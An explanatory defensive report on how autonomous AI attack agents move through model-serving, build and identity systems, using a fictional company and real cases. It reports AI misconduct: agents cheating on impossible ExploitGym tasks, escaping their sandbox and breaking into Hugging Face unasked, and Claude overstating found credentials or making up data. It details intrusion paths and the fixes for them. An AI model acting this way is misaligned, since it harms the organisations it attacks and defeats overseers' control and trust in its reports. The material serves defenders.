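# Securing model-serving, build and identity systems against autonomous attack agents

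## The systems under attack and the agents that attack them

A company that builds or hosts AI models depends on servers that run the models, pipelines that build and publish its software, and identity systems that decide who or what may log in. Since 2025, some intruders targeting these systems have used attack agents. An attack agent is a language model, connected to tools, that plans and carries out steps of an intrusion, choosing each action based on the results of the last. It moves between systems mostly by finding and using credentials. A credential is anything that proves the right to access a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

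### Brackwater, an imaginary company

Brackwater is a fictional company with forty employees. It has trained a language model that reads insurance claims, and insurers pay to send the model documents. They can also upload datasets of old claims, which Brackwater uses to tune a version of the model to their business.

A customer's request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the customer's key, counts usage and passes the request to the model endpoint. The endpoint is the network address where the running model accepts requests. When the model starts up, it loads its weights from cloud storage. The weights are a very large file of numbers produced by training, and they account for most of the value of what Brackwater owns. Uploaded datasets go instead to the data-processing workers, which are server processes that open and convert datasets or model files. These workers deserve more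 suspicion than anything else at the company because the files they open come from strangers.

The model and the workers both run on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source platform for running software across many machines. Programs on it run in containers, and Kubernetes' *Concepts* describes a container as a way to package an application with whatever it needs to run. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes deploys, is one or more containers that share storage and a network address. Kubernetes' *Pods* adds that a pod's containers always run on the same machine, which is called a node. A node can be a physical computer or, as at Google Cloud, a virtual one. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of nodes plus a control plane, the software that manages them. People and programs send instructions to the control plane through its API server. Brackwater has one cluster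 of twelve nodes. Four have graphics processors and run the model, and the other eight run everything else.

The node's operating system isolates its pods from one another, so an intruder who breaks out of one pod and takes over the node can reach every other pod on it and the credentials inside them.

When a Brackwater engineer changes code, an automated build pipeline tests it, builds it into a container image (the stored file from which a container starts) and publishes the image to a package registry. The pipeline is also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and delivery. Brackwater runs its build jobs as pods in the same cluster to save money. The registry is a server that stores software packages and container images, and also fetches and caches public packages from outside. A deployment tool, which also runs as a pod, then starts the new version. Staff log in through the identity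 provider, which issues tokens to both people and programs.

### Why one credential opens the next door

Authentication establishes who or what is asking for access, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Brackwater's cluster performs both checks whenever a program calls the API server. To authenticate the program, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the server checks its token's signature, whether the token has expired, whether the objects it refers to still exist, and its audience, meaning the system for which the issuer intended it. The server then applies role-based rules, which might allow the program to read one list and change nothing. Neither check is good at detecting a stolen token, because its signature is genuine.

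A password is a secret that someone presents to log in. A token is a signed statement that the identity provider issues after login, identifying the holder and specifying where the token is valid and, usually, when it expires. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that many identity terms have no single consistent definition. Other systems accept the token without seeing the password or the code from the employee's phone, so someone who steals a token after login needs neither. The identity provider signs tokens with its signing key, and anyone who holds that key can make valid tokens at will, for any account.

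Most of Brackwater's accounts are machine identities, which belong to programs, servers or pipelines rather than people. In Kubernetes, these are called service accounts. Kubernetes assigns one to every pod. Unless an administrator turns this off, it also puts the account's credential, a token, inside the pod, even if the program there doesn't need it. The default account can do almost nothing, so the risk comes from granting it more permissions. Since version 1.22, the tokens placed in pods have been short-lived credentials that expire within minutes or hours, and Kubernetes renews them automatically. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, although the Kubernetes project advises against it.

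Programs also need passwords and keys for other services. A secrets store keeps these in one place and releases them to programs with the right identity. The Kubernetes project warns that its built-in store leaves entries unencrypted by default. Brackwater could use an external store instead, but a program would still need its machine identity to open it, and an attacker who had stolen that identity could open it too.

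One component trusts another when it accepts the other's credential and acts on it. At Brackwater the links look like this:

| Component | Credential it holds | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Key to the model endpoint | The model, with no customer checks |
| Model endpoint | Storage key | The model weights |
| Data-processing worker | Storage key | Customers' uploaded datasets |
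| Build pipeline | Publishing token | The registry, and so the images the cluster runs |
| Deployment tool | Machine identity that may start pods anywhere | Nearly everything in the cluster |
| Identity provider | Signing key | Every system that accepts its tokens |

An intruder who gets code running on a worker may be able to change what Brackwater deploys without guessing a password. The worker's own key opens only the uploaded datasets. But if the intruder then takes over the node, and the deployment tool is running there, the intruder gains an identity that may start pods. According to Kubernetes' own guidance, anyone who can create a pod that uses a secret can also see the secret, even where the rules forbid reading it directly. One of those secrets is the build pipeline's publishing token. With it the intruder can alter an image in the registry, and Brackwater's next deployment will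 run the altered image.

The blast radius of a component or credential is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. The worker's key has a fairly small blast radius, while that of the deployment tool's identity is about the size of the company. Real companies have links like these too. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on how people abuse its Claude models, describes a criminal case in which intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud in roughly three hours.

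### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' actions sorted by goal. The October 2026 edition lists fifteen goals for attacks on company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

Two of them come before the break-in: reconnaissance, which is gathering information about Brackwater, and resource development, which is getting servers, accounts and tools ready. Initial access is the first entry, perhaps through a hostile dataset, and execution is running the intruder's code, here on the worker. The intruder then looks around (discovery), steals credentials (credential access) and tries to gain higher permissions (privilege escalation). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, observes that intruders can often enter and explore a network without special permissions but need them to achieve their goals.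 Lateral movement is using access to one system to gain access to others. These steps don't have to happen in this order, and intruders usually repeat the middle ones, using credentials from each new system to get into another.

Meanwhile, the intruder needs persistence, the ability to keep or regain access after a restart, a clean-up or the loss of one foothold. Command and control is the channel through which the intruder steers the compromised machines. Stealth means making malicious activity look normal, and defence impairment means breaking the logs and alarms. The intruder then gathers data (collection) and transfers it out (exfiltration), and may also damage or manipulate systems, which MITRE lists as impact.

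Eviction means removing every route by which an attacker can return. If Brackwater cancels one stolen token while the intruder still has a second account, it has not evicted the intruder. A hard barrier is a control that blocks an action no matter how often the attacker tries it, unless the control itself has a flaw. An example is a network rule that lets workers connect only to their storage. A friction control makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive, as when Brackwater scatters its internal documentation across a dozen badly organised sites. A canary credential is a fake credential planted so that any use of it reveals an intruder.

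### What an attack agent consists of

An agent consists of a model, tools, a memory and a loop. The model takes in the goal and the latest results and generates the next action. It cannot access a network by itself, so it needs tools, which are programs that run a command, open a web page or scan a range of addresses. The memory is a record kept outside the model. The loop is ordinary software that carries out each action, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next one, until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. Engineers call everything around the model the scaffolding.

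Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. The agent used mostly standard open-source security-testing tools. It kept text files listing the services and credentials found so far and the progress of the attack, which let it resume after interruptions. One instance of the model split the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to other instances.

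Automated attacks long predate agents. A conventional script follows steps that its author fixed in advance, so it stops being useful when a server is not where the author expected. An agent revises its actions as results come in, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the central difference between the two. If a key found on Brackwater's worker fails at the registry, the agent can read the error message, work out that the key belongs to the storage service, and try it there.

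### Three degrees of autonomy

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) divides autonomy into six levels, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) divides it into five. Someone defending a network mostly needs to know only whether a human is doing the work, approving it, or absent.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, a human runs the intrusion and uses AI for single tasks, such as writing a piece of malware. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement. The sample covers one company's models and only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it is a rough guide to attackers in general. It does show that you can infer little about autonomy from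 the product someone uses, because 80% of these people had misused Claude Code, an agentic tool. The sensible rule in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is to judge autonomy by the authority the system exercised in the event and ignore the maximum its maker advertises.

At the middle degree, the agent carries out the intrusion and a human approves the key decisions, as in the espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in that campaign. People chose the targets and gave approval before the agent began active exploitation, used stolen credentials to move further in, or made the final theft of data. In one sequence the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding AI in this executing or orchestrating role in most of the operations it published, though it selected them for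 being notable and says they are not typical misuse.

At the highest degree of autonomy, no human directs the agent's steps, though someone may have started it and given it a goal. Researchers have been building such systems for a while. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive systems at a high level of autonomy, operating largely without human approval. Attacks by such systems outside the laboratory are more recent. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an attack from end to end in the real world. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described such an attack.

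*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, or how far an agent acts without its user, from how well the agent performs. An agent can easily have more autonomy than skill. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and the operators had to check its results.

### Attackers and dupes

"AI agent security" often refers to a different problem, in which a company's own agent obeys hostile text. Suppose Brackwater gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to pass on confidential files. The stranger is misusing Brackwater's assistant and may not be using any AI of their own. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, was of this type. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the victim did not have to click on the malicious email, because Copilot retrieved it automatically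 while answering the user's request.

An attack agent works from the start for the intruder, or at least against the owner of the systems it enters. Brackwater can protect its assistant by limiting what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's text, but those limits don't stop an attack agent that already has code running on a worker. The threat from that agent depends on which credentials it can reach and what they give access to.

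## What attack agents have done in tests and in real intrusions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release, has published some of the most careful measurements of how far an attack agent can get by itself. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through machine by machine. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to get all the way through one of its corporate networks. By December, it had reported that two models beat a much harder network in every run they finished. Real intrusions are a less reliable guide to ability because nobody controls the conditions, but they show how attackers use that ability.

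### The first complete takeover of a test network

The AI Security Institute tests models with capture-the-flag challenges, small puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

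Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI built The Last Ones to test whether models can combine the dozens of skills an intrusion needs in the right order. It is a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The network is small and weakly defended, and its builders left a route open for models to find. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A run that stops at step 22 counts as a failure, although an intruder who got that far at a real company would already be well inside its network.

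AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its success rate partly reflects the limit AISI chose.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had finished it in 3 of 10, but the improvement could be luck. With only ten attempts each, the results are compatible with true success rates of about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and about 26% to 88% for the newer one. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range that involves operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment), in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no model had finished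 that range before. In April the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of it.

AISI has underestimated how fast the cyber capabilities of AI models are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. This raised the estimated yearly growth from slightly under threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

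### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. The network also has single sign-on, a workstation reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks suspicious behaviour).

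The agent started on a Linux machine attached to this network, AISI's hardest, with no login for any of the company's systems. It was given only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest by recovering the password hash of the built-in Administrator account. (A hash is a scrambled form in which a system stores a password.)

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome for three OpenAI models. The table lists it alongside the earlier tests.

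| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
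| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be excellent for an attacker. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

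The two Astra models cost about the same per hour, $10 or $11, so GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper mainly because it finishes sooner. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of $168 is a fairer summary of the model's performance. But an attacker who launched twelve attempts at once and stopped the rest when the first succeeded would pay roughly $600 at these prices and wait about five hours. Twelve simultaneous attempts would also be much easier to detect on a monitored network.

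AISI seems to have found how the agents attacked as striking as how often they succeeded. The agents had to find a route that the builders and reviewers had missed, whereas on a range with a planted route an agent can get through by recognising a familiar weakness. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, tested them with experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in any of its earlier ranges. It had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

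### What the tests made easier

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore show what the models can do, and the public versions would behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested and offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security users.

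A router configuration error also gave the agents a better start than AISI had intended, because it let them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services, and the servers that hold the company's accounts, without first compromising any outward-facing machines. AISI treats the test as one of assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has a foothold. This makes Zero Energy weaker evidence about breaking in, but the error matters much less for what agents do once inside. An agent could also start inside at Brackwater, where a hostile dataset could put it on a data-processing worker. In its next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

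Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, but the simulated company had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm or disconnect a machine. An agent that experiments for 15 hours must fail often, and at a company with competent monitoring, some of those failures would set off alarms. On Zero Energy, they only delayed the agent. The Last Ones had no defensive tools at all.

Zorz also lists two technical gaps. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates some stored credentials from the rest of the operating system, because it worked badly with the range's nested virtual machines. That is a notable gap in a test where the goal is to obtain a credential, although it is hard to know how many of the agents' routes the feature would have closed. The systems also had only patches from before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

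The Zero Energy network was small and entirely on-premises. It had no cloud identity provider, no real users making mistakes and no forgotten old servers. A messier network could make an attack easier or harder, because it offers more ways in but takes longer to explore. Brackwater, with its Kubernetes cluster and cloud storage, is quite different, so applying the result there takes some inference. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve it, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

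### A second evaluator's results

The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on its own tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on isolated challenges in network attack simulation, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% for staying hidden (evasion).

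GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of isolated network tasks but never solved Zero Energy. Errors that compound over many steps could explain part of this difference. Suppose an agent gets each step of an attack right 94% of the time and gives up at its first mistake. It will complete a 32-step attack in 0.94³², or about 14%, of its attempts. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.64%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to about 89%. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent that lacks a skill will probably fail the second time too. Zero Energy was also harder than a string of familiar tasks. But the arithmetic helps explain why a modest gain in reliability or error recovery can turn a model that never finishes an attack into one that nearly always does. It also suggests that scores on isolated tasks are a poor basis for ruling out an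 attack.

GPT-6 Astra, however, was much better than its predecessor at getting through Zero Energy but hardly better at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests. If that result holds, defenders who monitor the network have an advantage that AISI's runs could not measure.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model beat Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time. The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but it lacked Credential Guard and had a misconfigured router. AISI's result shows that a competent design with one overlooked error may fail, but neither result is enough to conclude that good security practice has stopped working.

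### The espionage campaign of 2025

Agents were breaking into real organisations with human help months before any model completed The Last Ones. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did most of the work between human approvals.

Much of that work was handling credentials. Once a person had approved an attack, Claude queried internal services, took authentication certificates from configuration files, and tried the credentials it found on databases, container registries, logging systems and internal APIs. It determined on its own which credentials worked on which services and what privileges they gave. An attack agent would have to do roughly the same to get from Brackwater's worker to its registry.

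In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the database, extracted password hashes, identified the most powerful accounts and sorted the results by intelligence value. It also created a new account as a way back in. The human reviewed the findings and approved what to exfiltrate. In Anthropic's account, that approval came after Claude had downloaded the complete results, so it was a rather late checkpoint.

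People account for about 5% of the time in that example, lower than the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them over the whole campaign. The larger figure presumably includes choosing targets and starting each operation. Neither figure measures the importance of people's decisions, since the most important one, such as whether to attack a government agency, might take only two minutes.

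Anthropic infers the degree of autonomy from the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, and from how much more data the model took in than text it produced. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are also fast. But Anthropic could also examine how the attackers had used Claude, and few investigators of a break-in have that kind of access. It could see much less of what happened inside the victims' networks.

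Claude was also unreliable. It claimed credentials that did not work, presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, and occasionally made up data. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later the obstacle looks smaller, at least where success is easy to verify. On Zero Energy, success meant obtaining the Administrator's hash, and the Astra models had it at the end of every completed run.

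### From a notebook server to a database

On 10 May 2026 an intruder used a published vulnerability to break into an internet-facing server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a web page. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) uses records held by Sysdig, a cloud security company, to reconstruct what followed. The intruder found two cloud credentials on the server and used them to fetch an SSH key, a credential for remote login, from Amazon's secrets store. It then used the key to log in to a bastion, a server through which staff reach a company's internal machines. In eight short sessions over 113 seconds, it searched the bastion and copied the entire contents of an internal database.

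The attack chain depended on a missing software update, cloud credentials stored on an exposed server, permission for those credentials to read an SSH key, and a database password saved in a file on the bastion. Fixing any one of these would have broken the chain at that point, though an agent might then have looked for another route.

Sysdig gives the duration as under an hour, but its own timeline runs for almost 69 minutes. After leaving the notebook server, the intruder paused for 48 minutes, then took less than six minutes to get from the first use of the cloud credentials to the last database session. Clark suggests that the attacker spent the pause moving the stolen values from one set of tools to another, although he gives the gap as four minutes, which does not fit his timeline. A person may have done this. Sysdig claims that an agent drove the intrusion after the initial break-in,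 and its evidence comes mostly from the last two minutes.

Clark accepts that speed and parallel connections prove nothing, and relies on four other signs that something was composing the attack as it went along:

- The intruder copied tables from a database whose purpose nothing on the bastion revealed. The selection resembled the layout of a known AI workflow application, plus a table of credentials that the application doesn't have.
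- A comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands. A person might type that, but hardly while working from six network addresses at once.
- The commands marked off and shortened their own output, as if for a program that could take in only a limited amount of text.
- Values from earlier results, such as the database password, turned up in later commands.

The first sign is weaker than Clark suggests. The intruder had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so it may have read the credentials table's name there rather than guessed it. That would make this another example of the intruder using its own earlier results. A careful programmer could also have produced the formatting. The stray comment is harder to explain away, and together the signs make an agent the most likely explanation for the final phase. They don't show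 who chose the target or how closely that person was following the intrusion.

It is also unclear what the intruder took, and Sysdig doesn't say whether the systems belonged to a customer or were decoys set up to attract attackers. If they were decoys, the case is still good evidence of how an agent behaves, but nobody lost any data and the attack may have been easier than usual.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

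In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a larger operation, which CyberInsider says took place in the second quarter of the year. Google's account draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. A suspected criminal group broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group stole thousands of third-party credentials.

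SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an intrusion that people began and AI agents continued. Once inside the cloud, the attacker assembled the agent system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prepared playbooks in text files. The agents then scanned for weaknesses and harvested credentials, fixing errors and switching between network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, so to everyone else it looked like a legitimate organisation's normal activity.

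ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the six hours included planning and building the campaign as well as executing it. That probably understates the time slightly, because somebody had prepared the playbooks beforehand. The playbooks also make the campaign a cross between a script and an agent. The attacker set the general procedure in advance, and the agents kept it going when something broke. That may be enough autonomy for mass theft.

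The number of stolen credentials also does not measure how many were used, and some of the thousands may have expired or opened nothing of value. The organisations that issued them would still have to replace them.

### CyberStrikeAI and two more human attacks

In October 2026 TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, published an analysis of three servers that attackers had left exposed on the internet. The servers contained tools, target lists, results and command histories. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the three operations, which relied on AI to very different degrees.

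In the first case, the operator used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source security testing tool that divides an attack among 44 agents. It handles every stage of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to exfiltration, and writes a report. In a short period, the operator used it against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The tool produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of the evidence, which suggests that it was running a standard process with little attention from the operator.

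TrendAI describes what happened to the 19 organisations as "validation activity", which roughly means that the system checked whether weaknesses were real. This does not amount to 19 break-ins. The figure of 44 agents reflects how the software divides its work, and one capable agent might do the same job.

A person led the second operation, using a language model to help plan it and write tools. It lasted 24 days in August and September, and the attacker was partly looking for other people's AI services to use as cheap computing capacity. One victim, whose mapping server still had its default credentials, lost land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. The third operator, who was experienced, used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and is thought to have run at least six campaigns since January. The clearest theft among the three operations was in a human-led attack,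 while the most automated operation had the fewest publicly known results.

TrendAI found no evidence that the three shared an operator and could not establish which AI models they had used. Its researchers concluded that attackers still look for unsecured systems, but AI lets them check thousands at once.

### How much the field reports can bear

All four accounts come from companies with something to sell. Sysdig sells the runtime threat detection it recommends in its report, and Google and TrendAI sell security services. The campaign Anthropic described was embarrassing for the company because its own product had carried it out, but Anthropic also argues in its report that defenders need capable models such as Claude. These incentives don't make the facts wrong, and Sysdig published enough detail for a reader to correct its headline, which is more than most vendors do. The incentives have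 more effect on which cases companies publish and how they describe them. A company that has found its "first" AI-driven intrusion is unlikely to describe it as a small advance on scripted attacks.

Reports of real attacks mostly leave out failures. Anthropic gives the number of targets and an approximate number of confirmed intrusions, and most of the targets were not confirmed victims. Sysdig describes one successful intrusion. Google gives a figure for stolen credentials but not for the systems that resisted, and TrendAI reports 19 organisations but not how many of them the attackers entered. Reports like these can show that an attack is possible, but not how often such attacks succeed.

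The public record must also be missing some successful attacks. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of running an openly downloadable model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI provider could monitor it. TrendAI got its evidence because three operators left their servers open. The record therefore leans towards attackers who used a commercial model or were careless, and probably under-represents the more competent ones.

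A person set up each of these operations, and each claim of autonomy covers only part of the attack. Anthropic and TrendAI based their claims on records from the attacker's side, while Sysdig had to infer that an agent was involved from the commands that reached the victim. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in a company's own test, is a stronger example of an attack without human direction.

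### From test ranges to real networks

In September 2025 no model could have finished The Last Ones, but a state-sponsored group was using a model to get into real organisations, with people supplying the judgement that it lacked. A model that fails a test of full autonomy can still be dangerous when someone helps it with the hard parts, and AISI's ranges don't measure what a model can do with that help.

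The field cases were also easier than Zero Energy in that the weaknesses their investigators describe were mostly familiar, such as a published vulnerability, a password in a file or a default login. Nothing in the public accounts resembles the original research the Astra models did. The attackers may not have had models that good at the time, or may not have needed them. Basic repairs would have stopped much of what has happened so far, but they are less certain to protect against what AISI has now measured.

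The tests provide little evidence about how agents fare against detection. In April AISI announced that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated protection but still nobody to respond, so its perfect scores don't measure how an agent would fare against a team that notices it partway through and starts revoking credentials. The closest evidence is Irregular's evasion scores of about 50%, which come from isolated challenges. An intruder that has to stay hidden through many steps would need to evade detection much more reliably, unless it can finish before anyone reacts. In the Sysdig case, the attacker finished copying the database less than six minutes after the first cloud request.

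## How test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked them to carry out. They got in by uploading a dataset. Less than a day after the first secret leaked, they had administrator rights on at least one of the company's Kubernetes clusters. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had copied private source code and a handful of private datasets.

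Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published unusually detailed accounts. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, Hugging Face describes the attack step by step and admits several of its own configuration mistakes. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) retells that timeline as a series of access failures. Delinea sells identity security products and draws lessons that favour them, but the times and weaknesses it lists come from Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's later technical report covers the same days from the attackers' side. All times here are in UTC.

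### The test, and a base outside it

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in software. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a target program using one specified vulnerability and bring back a flag, a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, had never been solved by any model. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited as intended (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Both figures can be right only if models passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating.

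Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. They spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' transcripts. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but on 8 July they got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in the package registry that supplied the sandbox with software. The next day they reached a security-testing application that someone had put on Modal, a cloud computing service, and that anyone could use without logging in. They gained root, meaning full control, inside its container and ran the rest of the campaign from there. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. A login requirement would have kept them off this machine, though they would presumably have looked for another. They were already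 using leaked credentials elsewhere. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports four accounts on four public services. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

### From an uploaded dataset to code on 41 workers

The agents needed an account to upload anything to Hugging Face. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, all with write permission. Their owners had evidently published them by mistake. Automatically scanning public files and immediately cancelling any tokens found would have disabled these 14. At most, this would have slowed an attack, because a human attacker could simply have registered an account. The agents did try to create accounts, but OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded.

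Hugging Face's data-processing workers automatically open uploaded datasets to convert them and show a preview. HDF5, a common format for scientific data, allows a file to point to contents stored in another file. The agents uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker itself. At 04:38 on 11 July, a worker opened it and returned its own environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. Still without running any code of their own, the agents used the same method to get the worker's source code, which showed them how the service turned a dataset's configuration into actions.

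The agents had earlier tried to make the worker fetch remote addresses, including the one from which a cloud machine gets its credentials, but a list of permitted addresses blocked every attempt. Nothing equivalent limited which local files the worker could open. Confining the loader to the uploaded file would have closed this route. Opening strangers' files in a separate process that holds no secrets would have closed it too, and would also work against undiscovered flaws. A good rule for estimating the risk, from Delinea, is that a flaw that lets an outsider read arbitrary files exposes at least every credential the program holds.

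The second way in let the agents run code. A dataset's configuration could contain a template, which is text with placeholders for software to fill in, and the worker evaluated the template without restricting what it could do. An untrusted user could therefore put code in the configuration and the worker would run it. Treating the configuration as plain data would have prevented this, as would a template engine that allows only a short list of harmless operations.

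OpenAI dates the first command on a worker to 16:07 on 11 July. Its agents eventually ran code on 41 workers in several cloud regions, which gave them more places to look for credentials. Reaching that many took less skill than it might seem, because many workers doing the same job have the same flaw.

### From a worker to the cluster's secrets

Kubernetes had put a token in the worker's pod, as it does by default. The agents also obtained a stronger identity from the cloud provider. A program on a cloud machine can get temporary credentials for that machine from a metadata service, and Hugging Face's pods could reach this service, so code in one pod could act as the machine it ran on. Delinea considers this the best point to have stopped the attack, since blocking pods from the metadata service is a configuration change. Hugging Face has now blocked this access for all its workloads.

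The node's credentials gave only limited access. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models involved, used the same method on another worker and could read only that node and its pod. The cluster denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets.

Other agents got further by acting as the node and having the cluster issue new tokens for the storage driver, the software that connects pods to disks. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and the driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. A narrower role for the driver and tighter limits on who may request tokens for it would have helped.

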